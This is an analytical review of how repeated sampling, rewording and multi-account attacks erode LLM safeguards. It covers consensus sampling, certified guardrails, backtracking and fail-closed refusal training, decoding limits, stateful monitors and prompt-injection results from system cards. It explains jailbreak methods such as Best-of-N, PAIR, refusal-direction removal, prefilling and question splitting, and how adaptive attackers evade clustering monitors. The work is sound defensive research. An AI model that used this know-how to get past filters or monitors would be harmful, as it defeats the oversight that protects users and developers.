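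The acceptance rule can also favour rare draws. It rejects an off-topic text when the large model gives it a much higher probability than the guide does. If a different prompt makes the same text improbable enough, the rule accepts it. Emde and colleagues note that an attacker therefore has to look for prompts that make the wanted text less likely. VALID can therefore prevent a model from often giving one particular off-topic answer, but many different off-topic answers can still get through if each is very unlikely.

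In the medical test, Llama-3-8B was the large model and the guide had 184 million parameters. When the probability of producing each text in the off-topic set was limited to one in 100,000, VALID wrongly rejected 15 percent of the on-topic answers. The score on a medical question benchmark fell from 73.4 to 66.7 percent at this limit, and to 47.7 percent at a limit of one in ten billion. More rounds let more good answers through but also increase T in the bound.

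An answer can also be on topic and still be unsafe. "Once a year" is a fair answer to how often to file a tax return and a bad one to how often to shower, and a guide that isn't given the question can't distinguish the two cases. Emde and colleagues expect VALID to keep a model from answering on other subjects, but they don't expect it to make the model's advice on its own subject sound.

### Agreement between models

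Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a bound that covers all harmful answers at once. Their method needs several models, of which at least s are safe, though nobody has to know which ones. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. Every model then calculates the probability that it would have written that answer. The algorithm accepts the answer with probability

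(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities)

and otherwise tries again. After R rounds without an acceptance, it abstains.

Suppose there are three models and s = 2. If all three give an answer a probability of 0.1, the algorithm always accepts it. If one model gives an answer a probability of 0.5 and the other two each give it about 0.001, the algorithm accepts it only about 0.6 percent of the time. The rate is low because an answer that only one model is likely to write is suspicious, even if it looks harmless.

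The chance of drawing a given text in one round is its average probability over all the models. Multiplying by the chance of acceptance cancels that average and leaves the average of the text's s smallest probabilities, which can't exceed its average probability over the s safe models, whichever they are. Summing this bound over all harmful texts gives a probability of at most e that one round returns something harmful, where e is the safe models' average probability of producing harmful text. Over R rounds, the probability of returning something harmful is at most R × e.

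The proof holds for any definition of harm, including one that nobody has written down. Kalai and colleagues were concerned with hidden dangers, such as a model that conceals a secret message in an ordinary picture or plants a security flaw in a long program. Safe models would almost never do this by accident, so e is tiny and remains small when multiplied by R.

Ordinary harmful requests are a harder case. If the safe models each have p = 0.001 for some prompt, then with R = 22 the algorithm guarantees only that the chance of a harmful answer is at most 2.2 percent per call, compared with 0.1 percent for one of the safe models alone. Over N calls the bound becomes N × R × e, which here exceeds 1 after 46 calls. Because e depends on the prompt, rewording can raise it too. Kalai and colleagues say that their method may be more useful against planted backdoors than against jailbreaks, because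 some jailbreaks work on many models at once. They also list as a limitation that unsafe answers accumulate over repeated calls.

A smaller R would tighten the bound, but the algorithm would then abstain more often. It abstains with probability exactly (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance of acceptance in one round. Z depends on how much the models overlap. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all possible texts, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never write the same thing. With three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1:

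| Rounds R | Largest possible abstention rate | Bound on risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 × e |
| 10 | 35% | 10 × e |
| 22 | 10% | 22 × e |
| 44 | 1% | 44 × e |

An attacker can call again after an abstention, so abstaining protects a single call much better than it protects a series of calls.

The main practical doubt is whether language models' outputs overlap enough. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap may shrink exponentially with the length of the answer unless developers design the models to overlap. Two good models can agree about everything and still phrase a paragraph differently. The method is more promising for yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas. For longer answers, the researchers suggest steering all the models towards the output of one small, trusted model.

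In what they call a sanity check, the researchers tested consensus sampling on images. Two sources generated ordinary images with the same open model, and a third used that model to hide a 20-digit card number in each image. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none on 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37 percent with one round to zero with four. However, the two ordinary sources were the same model, so their output distributions overlapped completely. Zero in 30 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 percent.

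### Always giving an answer

A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), removes the abstentions. Its algorithm, Reliable Consensus Sampling, runs the same R rounds but keeps a record of the answers it rejects. If every round fails, it takes the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance and returns the one that the more confident models give the highest probabilities.

The risk bound gains a second term:

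R × e + (1 − Z)^R × h

where h is the chance that the fallback returns something harmful. The researchers treat this term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks as R grows. That is reasonable when Z is large. But if Z is 0.001 and R is 22, the fallback supplies about 98 percent of the answers, and the bound then says almost nothing unless h is small for some other reason. The original algorithm would nearly always have abstained in that situation.

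In simulations, the new algorithm raised the "safe rate" from 12.6 to 77.4 percent on average, and the abstention rate fell from 75.8 percent to zero. The safe rate is the share of calls in which a safe model wrote the answer, so every abstention counts against it. Subtracting both figures from 100 gives the share of calls that returned an answer from an unsafe model:

| Simulated setting | Consensus sampling | Reliable Consensus Sampling |
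|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half of the models unsafe | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Half of the models unsafe | 11.7% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 15.6% | 32.1% |

The new algorithm is much more useful to someone who wants an answer, and a larger share of its answers come from safe models. But each call is also about twice as likely to return text from an unsafe model, and the rate per call is what matters for an attacker who can retry. These figures don't translate directly into a probability of harm, because an unsafe model's answer isn't always harmful and the researchers simulated the unsafe models by distorting the probabilities of real ones.

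Another proposal is to remove a model from the group after someone finds one of its answers unsafe. In the simulations, this step identified unsafe models with about 90 percent accuracy. It could slow an attacker down over many calls, but only if someone detects the harmful answers.

### A certificate for one attempt

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, statistically certified filters made of a general-purpose language model and written instructions on what to block. The developer sets the largest acceptable miss rate, such as 10 percent. The method then searches for instructions that keep the miss rate below that limit with 90 percent confidence and block as few harmless inputs as possible.

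The simpler version writes 20 sets of instructions and tests each on attacks not used to write them. It uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to calculate an upper limit on each set's miss rate, correcting for the chance that one of the 20 looks good by luck. A second version, CRISP, uses the test results to write better instructions. It reveals only limited information about the test attacks at each step, so that the search can't simply adapt to them.

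On held-out attacks, every certified filter in the main experiments stayed within its target miss rate. But the certificate covers only the average miss rate over attacks that resemble the test set, each tried once. Jawad and colleagues state that it does not cover attackers who send several queries or adapt to the filter. If each rewording of an attack independently had a 10 percent chance of getting past a filter certified at that miss rate, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts and a 90 percent chance within 22.

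The researchers also ran Best-of-N against some of the filters, a test that their guarantee does not cover. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, and GPT-4o-mini acted as the filter. Filters whose instructions came from two ordinary optimisation methods missed 80 percent of the attacks, one within 40 attempts and the other within 100. The CRISP filter with a 10 percent target missed at most 7 percent within 100 attempts.

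This is a strong result for a filter under retries. The filter missed 2 percent of attacks on a single try, and if those misses had been independent, about 87 percent of attacks would have got through within 100 attempts. Its misses must have come mostly from the same few attacks. The filter was also very strict, blocking 42 percent of harmless inputs. It ran at temperature 0, so resending the same text would have done little to help an attacker. Jawad and colleagues leave filters with sampled verdicts to future work.

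A tester could use the same statistics to certify a filter against repeated attempts. The tester would run the full 100 attempts on each test attack and count the attack as missed if any attempt got through. If none of 29 attacks got through, the tester could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 10 percent of similar attacks would succeed within 100 attempts. Testing a single filter, fixed in advance, would take 2,900 queries. The certificate would hold only for that number of attempts and that way of altering the text.

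## Can training, fixed answers or limits on attempts close the gap?

The defences described so far add a check or a vote to an existing model. A developer can also reduce the quantities in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N. Training can lower the harm probability p. Returning the same answer to the same prompt reduces the number of distinct draws, and limits on use reduce the number of attempts N.

Suppose every wording of a request has p = 0.001 and an attacker plans 1,000 attempts. The table gives the chance of at least one harmful answer.

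| Remedy | Same text every time | New wording every time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 63% |
| Training that cuts p to a tenth | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| One saved reply for each exact text | 0.1% | 63% |
| A limit of 100 attempts | 9.5% | 9.5% |

A saved reply nearly removes the risk from identical requests but doesn't reduce the risk from reworded ones. Training and limits on attempts reduce both risks, as long as the training also covers the new wordings and the attacker can't get around the limit. Using training and limits together would lower the chance of a harmful answer to about 1 percent.

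### Training a model to take back an answer

A model normally can't withdraw a token once it has written it, and a harmful beginning makes a harmful continuation more likely. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) adds a reset token to the vocabulary so that the model can start again. When the model writes this token, the service shows the user only what follows. The earlier text stays in the model's input, which can help the model write a safer second answer.

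In the first stage of training, the model learned to continue harmful beginnings with the reset token and a safe answer. In the second, it learned from pairs of answers, one better than the other. A reset after a harmful beginning counted as better than carrying on, and a reset after a safe beginning that led to a harmful answer counted as worse. On the safety tests, the Llama model reset in 0.2 percent of its answers after the first stage and in 49.9 percent after the second.

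The researchers compared these models with others trained on the same data without resets, using 1,033 harmful prompts:

| Model | Harmful greedy answers | Harmful answers in one draw | Prompts with a harmful answer in ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.8% | 25.2% | over 80% |
| Gemma-2-2B with backtracking | 6.1% | 7.6% | 39% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.2% | 14.4% | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B with backtracking | 1.5% | 2.8% | 16% |

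Moving from greedy decoding to sampling more than doubled the rate of harmful answers from the ordinary models, but raised it by only about 1.5 percentage points in the models with backtracking. This may be because sampling also gives the model many chances to reset during a harmful answer. Suppose the reset token has a probability of 3 percent after each of 100 harmful tokens. Greedy decoding would never pick it, but sampling would pick it at least once in about 95 percent of these answers.

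Repeated sampling still reduces the benefit of backtracking. For Llama, backtracking cut the chance of a harmful answer in a single draw about fivefold, but cut the share of prompts that failed within ten draws only about fourfold. For Gemma, the reduction fell from more than threefold for one draw to about twofold for ten. Zhang, Chi and colleagues call the backtracking models "asymptotically" safer because their failure rates rose more slowly. Ten draws can't establish that, since a prompt with any p above zero eventually produces a harmful answer. The researchers also concede that safety under sampling is "still far from user expectations".

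The starting rates are high partly because the researchers used models without their developers' safety training, which would have confused the comparison. The classifier Llama Guard 2 helped select the training examples and also graded the results, which could favour backtracking if the models learned to avoid what it flags.

Resets also use computation. On the harmful prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first visible token, and the service produced about 12 percent less usable text in the same time. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

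### Training a model to refuse in more than one way

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, address a weakness in how models refuse. Researchers can often find a refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activations that is stronger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. A simple estimate is

r = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

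Removing this pattern from an activation h means subtracting the part of h that points along r:

new h = h − [(h · r) / (r · r)] × r

Doing this throughout a model makes it comply with most harmful requests. All six jailbreaks in the study weakened the same pattern, by up to 83 percent. Coalson and Hong call such a model "fail-open", because the failure of one mechanism is enough to make it comply. In a "fail-closed" model, the other mechanisms would still produce a refusal.

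Their training method repeats three steps. It finds a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing, removes that direction and all those found earlier, and trains the model to refuse harmful prompts without them. A second training goal keeps the answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's. The researchers ran ten rounds and kept the version that best resisted a set of trial attacks.

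On Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions from the finished model raised the share of harmful answers from zero to 1 percent. The same test raised the share to 97 percent in a model whose training had removed only the latest direction in each round, because that model could keep relying on old directions.

They then ran Best-of-N, which randomly alters the request before each attempt. The table includes DeepRefusal, a rival method that removes the original refusal direction at random points in the model and trains the model to keep refusing.

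| Model | Training | 1,200 attempts | 3,600 attempts | 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 91.4% | 98.0% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B | Fail-closed | 8.4% | 12.7% | 14% |
| Llama-2-7B | DeepRefusal | 11.7% | 21.7% | 24% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 73.9% | 81.3% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Fail-closed | 7.5% | 11.1% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B | DeepRefusal | 1.3% | 4.4% | 8% |

This is a large improvement, and it holds when the attacker changes the text every time. An attacker with one particular question would probably fail after 7,200 attempts, but one who would accept an answer to any of 20 questions would probably get answers to two or three.

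On Gemma-2-2B, a test that stopped at 1,200 attempts would have made DeepRefusal look almost six times as safe as the fail-closed model. At 7,200 attempts, the rates were 8 and 12 percent. Every final rate is a multiple of 2 percent, which suggests that the test used about 50 requests. If so, the two rates represent four and six requests, a difference too small to rank the methods.

DeepRefusal's lower rate on Gemma came with many more false refusals. On 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the original model complied with 98 percent, the fail-closed model with 88 percent and DeepRefusal with 34 percent. But on Llama-2-7B, the fail-closed model complied with 46 percent and DeepRefusal with 60 percent. Training for the fail-closed models included 200 other prompts from the same collection, which may have helped those models on this test.

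Several refusal directions also protect less than several independent filters would. The jailbreaks weakened all five of the directions that the trained Llama-3-8B visibly used. Two of the attacks cut the first two directions by 53 to 58 percent and the next three by 25 to 45 percent. So an attack that weakens one mechanism tends to weaken the others, and multiplying their separate failure rates would underestimate p. Coalson and Hong didn't test reasoning models, which may refuse in ways that this method can't find.

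### Returning the same answer to the same request

A service can fix its answers by setting the temperature to zero, or by sampling an answer once, saving it and returning it whenever the same text arrives. The two methods fail differently. At temperature zero, a prompt with p = 0.001 normally gets its greedy answer, which is usually a refusal. With saved replies, about one such prompt in a thousand gets a harmful answer, and everyone who sends that prompt receives it until someone deletes it. (The "prompt caching" that AI companies sell is something else. It saves the work of reading a prompt, but the model still writes a new answer.)

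Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee the same answer every time. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

Servers process requests in batches, and the order of the additions depends on the batch size, which changes with the load. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) summarises an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which identified this as the main cause of the differences in text. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes software that produces identical text whatever the batch size but runs somewhat more slowly.

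These rounding differences matter most for safety when refusal and compliance are nearly tied. In the invented model at the beginning, "Sorry" had probability 0.500 and "No" 0.498, so a rounding difference could swap one refusal for the other, but it would not produce "Sure", which had probability 0.002. Larsen found that some labels changed across greedy runs, probably because those prompts were close to a tie.

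Some companies have also stopped letting customers change the decoding settings. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, according to AWS's model description, *Claude Opus 4.7*. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests to many models, says it now ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for this model. A customer using Amazon's Bedrock service instead got the error message "temperature is deprecated for this model", according to the bug report *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*.

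The change stops an attacker from searching for decoding settings that produce harmful answers, as Huang and colleagues did with open models. But it doesn't make the model give the same answer every time. If the company samples at a setting of its own, each retry is a new draw, with whatever p that setting gives.

An attacker can get around fixed answers by rewording the request, because each wording has its own answer. Suppose one wording in 500 has a harmful greedy answer. An attacker who tries 1,000 random wordings has an 86 percent chance of finding at least one, even though the service never samples. This is why Best-of-N kept working at temperature zero. In the temperature comparison described earlier, one fixed disguise was enough for most requests to the undefended models. Saved replies have the same weakness if the service treats a prompt as new when a single space changes.

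### Does a fixed answer hide the risk?

*Stochastic CHAOS* argues against making determinism the default. Its safety argument is that greedy tests make a model look safer than it is. The paper measures this with an "illusion index":

(success rate with 8 samples − greedy success rate) / success rate with 8 samples

In the paper's table, the index is 20 percent for Phi-2, a small model that failed on 60 percent of prompts under greedy decoding and 75 percent with eight samples. It is 89 percent for a version of DeepSeek-R1, which failed on 3 percent under greedy decoding and 28 percent with eight samples. The paper concludes that greedy decoding misses a larger share of the risk in more capable models.

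The table's caption attributes the results to "our simulations", so they are better read as an illustration than as measurements. The index also rises automatically when the greedy rate falls. For the five models with the lowest greedy rates, the gap between the two tests stayed within 25 to 27 percentage points, while the index ranged from 45 to 89 percent. The model with the highest index was also the safest of the seven under both tests.

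The basic objection to fixed answers is correct, but it applies to testing. A company can return fixed answers to the public and still sample thousands of answers in its own tests. *Stochastic CHAOS* itself recommends deciding how to serve a model separately from how to evaluate it, and accepts that some uses, such as reconstructing an incident, need exact repeats.

For a service that really runs at temperature zero, the most relevant test would use many wordings with one greedy answer each. Sampling would still be useful, since rewording is probably more likely to turn the greedy answer harmful for a prompt that produces harm in 30 percent of draws than for one that does so once in a million. Outside researchers can't measure p if the public service gives them only fixed answers, so the company would have to give them separate access with sampling turned on.

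Another drawback of fixed answers, which the paper also mentions, is that a prompt that works once works every time. Under sampling, a successful Best-of-N prompt usually fails when someone sends it again, so an attacker who shared one could not promise a result. With fixed answers, the same prompt would work for everyone. But the developer could also reproduce the failure easily, which makes it simpler to investigate and correct.

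### Limiting speed and limiting the total

A rate limit caps how many requests a customer can send in a given time. Anthropic's *Release Notes* for August 2025 warn that customers whose use rises sharply may get rate-limit errors because of "acceleration limits". Similar situations previously produced an error meaning the service was overloaded, so the limits seem meant to manage capacity.

Rate limits slow an attack but don't change its eventual chance of success. At ten requests a minute, 7,200 attempts take 12 hours. To reduce N, a company has to limit total attempts at the same goal, so it needs to recognise which requests belong together.

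A company could count refusals instead of requests. Suppose it suspends an account after 20 refusals of dangerous requests. With p = 0.001, an attacker has about a 2 percent chance of success before the suspension. With p = 0.2, the chance is about 99 percent. The limit works best when harmful answers are rare, so it would complement the test answers described in the previous section, which work best against prompts that often succeed.

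In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) studied account-level monitoring, in which the defender keeps a record of each user's past requests and answers and blocks the user if the record as a whole points to misuse. They were mainly concerned with attackers who split a dangerous question into parts that look harmless. A count of refusals would miss these attackers.

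They tested this kind of attack on 50 multiple-choice biology questions. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent correctly, mostly because it refused to answer. When the attacker split the questions into parts, it got 50.6 percent right, though some of those would have been lucky guesses. The attacker sent at most 12 requests per question, so a limit of 100 attempts would not have stopped it. For the same reason, *Magnet* (2026) argues that monitors should track what a user has "progressively enabled the system to produce over time", across separate conversations.

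### Recognising related requests from different accounts

An attacker can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. With a limit of 20 refusals each, 50 accounts allow 1,000 attempts, and the chance of success at p = 0.001 is back to 63 percent. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares requests from all users to counter this.

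An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request looks. Another program turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups the request with similar earlier ones. Once a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model processes the most suspicious examples together to check whether they are parts of one attack. Few requests reach this last step, so about 99 percent of traffic is hardly slower than with an ordinary monitor.

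The researchers hid attacks on computer systems, each split among several accounts, in ordinary traffic:

| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the attack traffic | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times the attack traffic | Grouping | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times the attack traffic | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times the attack traffic | Grouping | 65.8% | 1.47% |

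The advantage is moderate, and a large company handles far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. A service with a million harmless conversations a day would also wrongly refuse 14,700 of them each day if it refused 1.47 percent.

In a two-month exercise, six people attacked the monitor using 1,159 user identities. The result most relevant to retries was that the monitor caught repeated jailbreaks, although the researchers had designed it for tasks split into parts. It caught them because attackers reused variants of the same text after changing identity. The monitor flagged requests more often as related material built up in other sessions, but extra material within one conversation stopped helping early on.

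*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this monitor against attackers who keep trying. The monitor groups similar requests, has a language model review any group that reaches five, and blocks every later request that falls into a group judged harmful. If the review made no mistakes, an attacker would get only about five attempts before the monitor blocked further similar requests. At p = 0.001, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 0.5 percent.

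PAIR got past an ordinary filter for 80 percent of 35 harmful requests and past the grouping monitor for 9 percent, with up to 9,600 attempts at each request. A stronger automated search with up to 250,000 attempts had a success rate of 77 percent against the filter and zero against the monitor, which also stopped Best-of-N. These figures measure only whether requests got through, because no model answered them. The tests also left out other users' traffic, which might have made the attacks harder to pick out.

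Sabolić and colleagues then showed that attackers who adapt to the monitor can get past it for nearly every request, or make it block harmless users. They still consider the approach promising because ordinary filters do so little to stop repeated attempts.

### Innocent retries and privacy

Even without an attack, the grouping monitor blocked 3.5 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 0.35 percent for the ordinary filter. Similar requests often have innocent explanations, such as students asking about the same assignment or people rephrasing a question after an unhelpful answer. Users are especially likely to try again when a harmless request is refused, which can make them look like attackers. A limit on refusals is therefore harder to set if the model refuses too many harmless requests.

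A limit that counts only clearly dangerous requests would spare most users who ask harmless questions. The number of refusals also helps distinguish these users from attackers, because few people rephrase a harmless question 200 times, while an attacker whose chance of success per attempt is p = 0.001 can expect about 1,000 failures before the first success.

Comparing requests across accounts also means keeping information about people who have done nothing wrong. A company could keep only embeddings of most requests, but it would have to keep the text of suspicious ones for the reviewing model. Deleting records sooner protects privacy and may reduce false alarms. In Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' exercise, many false alarms came from ambiguous requests that stayed in memory too long. But deleting records sooner also gives an attacker who is willing to wait a fresh set of attempts.

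### Models that anyone can download

Nobody can enforce a limit on attempts with an open-weight model, because its developer has published the numbers that make it up. Someone with a copy can draw as many answers as their computer allows, choose any temperature and leave out the filters. Training is the only one of these safeguards that comes with the model, and as Zhang, Chi and colleagues note, further training on harmful examples can undo it. If the model had been trained with their method, the owner of a copy could also read the text before the reset token, or prevent the model from choosing that token.

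The owner can also write the first words of the answer and let the model continue. When Coalson and Hong did this with up to 25 tokens, their training cut the attack's average success rate across five models from 49.6 to 21.7 percent. With the training, three of the models gave harmful answers at most 5.5 percent of the time, but Llama-3-8B still gave them 83.5 to 87.5 percent of the time.

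## What do developers report about repeated attempts on current models?

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes the model and its safety tests. Most figures in these cards that depend on the number of attempts concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. An agent is a model that can act for its user, for example by sending messages or running programs.

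Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 has some of the newest detailed figures. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 0.1 percent of the time with one attempt, 0.7 percent with ten and 1.0 percent with 15. Anthropic released the model's successor on 9 November, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### How prompt injection differs from a harmful request

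An agent that nearly always ignores hidden instructions may still follow them occasionally, so repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success here too. But these tests don't measure the harm probability p of an unchanged harmful request. The attack text usually changes between attempts, so a rising success rate reflects both chance and the discovery of better attacks. The model also has to notice that an instruction did not come from its user, which is a different skill from refusing a user's harmful request, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

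Rare events are easier to count accurately in prompt injection tests than in tests for harmful text. A program can often check whether the agent deleted a file or sent the data, which avoids many judging errors.

The attempts can also be spread across many victims instead of coming from one persistent user. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. Even if each agent that reads the email has only a 0.1 percent chance of obeying it, at least one probably will. Limiting each account's attempts would not help, because each agent reads the email only once.

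### Results on the shared benchmark

Gray Swan's benchmark has 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its graphical interface. Gray Swan took the 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that had worked on several models. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these competitions.

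| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate at 15 attempts, 9.2 percent. Most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in graphical interfaces, where the success rate at 15 attempts was 4.1 percent, compared with 0.3 percent in coding and zero in tool use.

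The models' ranking is more informative than the exact figures, because Gray Swan keeps changing the benchmark. In Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5, attacks on that model succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 percent with 15, compared with 3.1 and 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, Opus 5's rate at 15 attempts had risen to 4.8 percent. The September results include nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, which probably explains most of the rise.

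The comparison between companies isn't quite like for like either. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such protections. Anthropic also leaves out models that were targets in the recent competitions, because attackers had tailored their attacks to those models.

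### Checking whether attempts are independent

If every attempt had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, the success rate at one attempt would determine all the others. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, show that this isn't so. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for 100, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. With independent attempts at 4.7 percent each, the rates would be

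1 − 0.953^10 = 38 percent, and 1 − 0.953^100 = 99 percent

The first prediction is fairly close, but the second is far too high. The same check works for other published results:

| Test | Attempts | Success per attempt | Prediction if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 10 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
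| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 17.8% | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 200 | 9.26% | over 99.9% | 77.5% |
| Fable 5.1, coding with injection filter | 200 | 2.05% | 98% | 45% |
| Fable 5.1, browser | 10 | 2.64% | 23% | 9% |

The reported rate is lower every time. One explanation is that the scenarios differ in difficulty, which slows the growth of the average, as described earlier for lists of harmful requests. Another is that attempts at the same scenario resemble each other. If an attacking program keeps trying variations on one idea that the model recognises, 200 attempts may be little more likely to succeed than a handful. The published totals fit both explanations. Running a second, differently trained attacker on the scenarios where the first failed would help tell them apart, because the second should also fail on scenarios that are hard in themselves.

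In the browser test, the 29 successful attempts on Fable 5.1 all came from 10 of the 110 scenarios. On average, about three of the ten attempts on each of these scenarios succeeded. A test with one attempt per scenario would have found about three of these 10 scenarios.

Fable 5.1's results on the shared benchmark are an apparent exception. Five of its 7,124 runs succeeded, or 0.07 percent. If attempts were independent, that rate would give a 0.7 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 1.0 percent in 15, which are the reported figures. Even if all five successes had come from a single scenario, the figures would have been about 0.6 and 0.9 percent. Five successes are too few to distinguish the two cases.

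The figures for Opus 4.6 also come from a small test. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against its graphical interface succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. These percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later test of graphical interfaces has 14 scenarios, so the safeguards probably protected three more scenarios. Eleven out of 14 is compatible with a true rate from about 49 to 95 percent.

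### Fixed attacks and trained attackers

The shared benchmark uses a fixed collection of attacks. Anthropic warns that such collections can give a false sense of security, since a model may resist known attacks but be vulnerable to new ones. The company therefore also reports results from Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to improve its attacks.

Shade, the attacker, makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trains it on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new ones, so it is adapted more to the scenarios than to the new models. In September, Gray Swan added a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows results for models with extended thinking turned on. The filter, which Anthropic calls a probe, inspects what the agent reads before the agent acts on it.

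| Model | Filter | Earlier attacker, per attempt | Earlier attacker, scenarios lost | Stronger attacker, per attempt | Stronger attacker, scenarios lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Off | 9.26% | 31 | 56.87% | 38 |
| Fable 5.1 | On | 2.05% | 18 | 12.80% | 36 |
| Opus 5 | Off | 2.68% | 27 | 90.93% | 40 |
| Opus 5 | On | 0.39% | 11 | 18.21% | 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.3% | 7 | 19.47% | 36 |
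| Sonnet 5 | On | 0.09% | 5 | 15.76% | 35 |

For Opus 5, the quality of the attacker mattered more than the number of attempts. Without the filter, the earlier attacker succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios (67.5 percent) after 200 attempts at each scenario. A single attempt by the stronger attacker succeeded 91 percent of the time on average.

VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test with 200 attempts and no safeguards. Later attackers succeeded in most or all of the coding scenarios on newer models, so the earlier result may reflect a weaker attacker as much as a resistant model.

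Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well, because they usually can't practise on the exact setting they want to attack and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points are reasonable for an attack on one company's agent, but they apply less to an email sent to many strangers, where each victim sees a single attempt and the attacker can practise on a publicly available agent first.

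### With and without the filter

The filter was much more effective against single attempts than against repeated ones. On Opus 5, it cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt by a factor of five, from 90.93 to 18.21 percent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Against the earlier attacker, it cut the rate about sevenfold and reduced the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack from 27 to 11.

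In graphical interfaces, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 14 scenarios, with or without the filter. Two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, compared with five against Opus 5. All five were in one scenario, so Opus 5 did better per scenario even though Fable 5.1 did better per attempt. Anthropic treats the difference in attempts as noise, and the difference of one scenario is no stronger as evidence.

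The best results came from using two safeguards together. In the browser test, Anthropic combined the filter with a classifier that can block dangerous actions. Attacks on Fable 5.1 then succeeded in none of the 110 scenarios, compared with 10 when all safeguards against injection were off. Earlier, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In the September test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven of 110 scenarios without the safeguards and none with them.

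These are good results, but Anthropic first generated the attacks against the older Opus 4.7, and the September test allowed only ten attempts per scenario. Zero losses in 110 scenarios are compatible with a loss rate of up to 2.7 percent on similar scenarios. Anthropic notes that an attack would have to defeat both safeguards, but the card doesn't show how often both safeguards miss the same attack.

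### When a filter switches to a weaker model

Some of Fable 5.1's failures came from an unexpected interaction between safeguards. Separate classifiers flag requests about hacking or biological weapons, and the service passes flagged requests to an older Claude model instead of refusing them. The coding attacks often set off the hacking classifier, so Opus 4.8, the older model, answered 95 percent of the requests in the earlier Shade test and about 64 percent in the stronger one.

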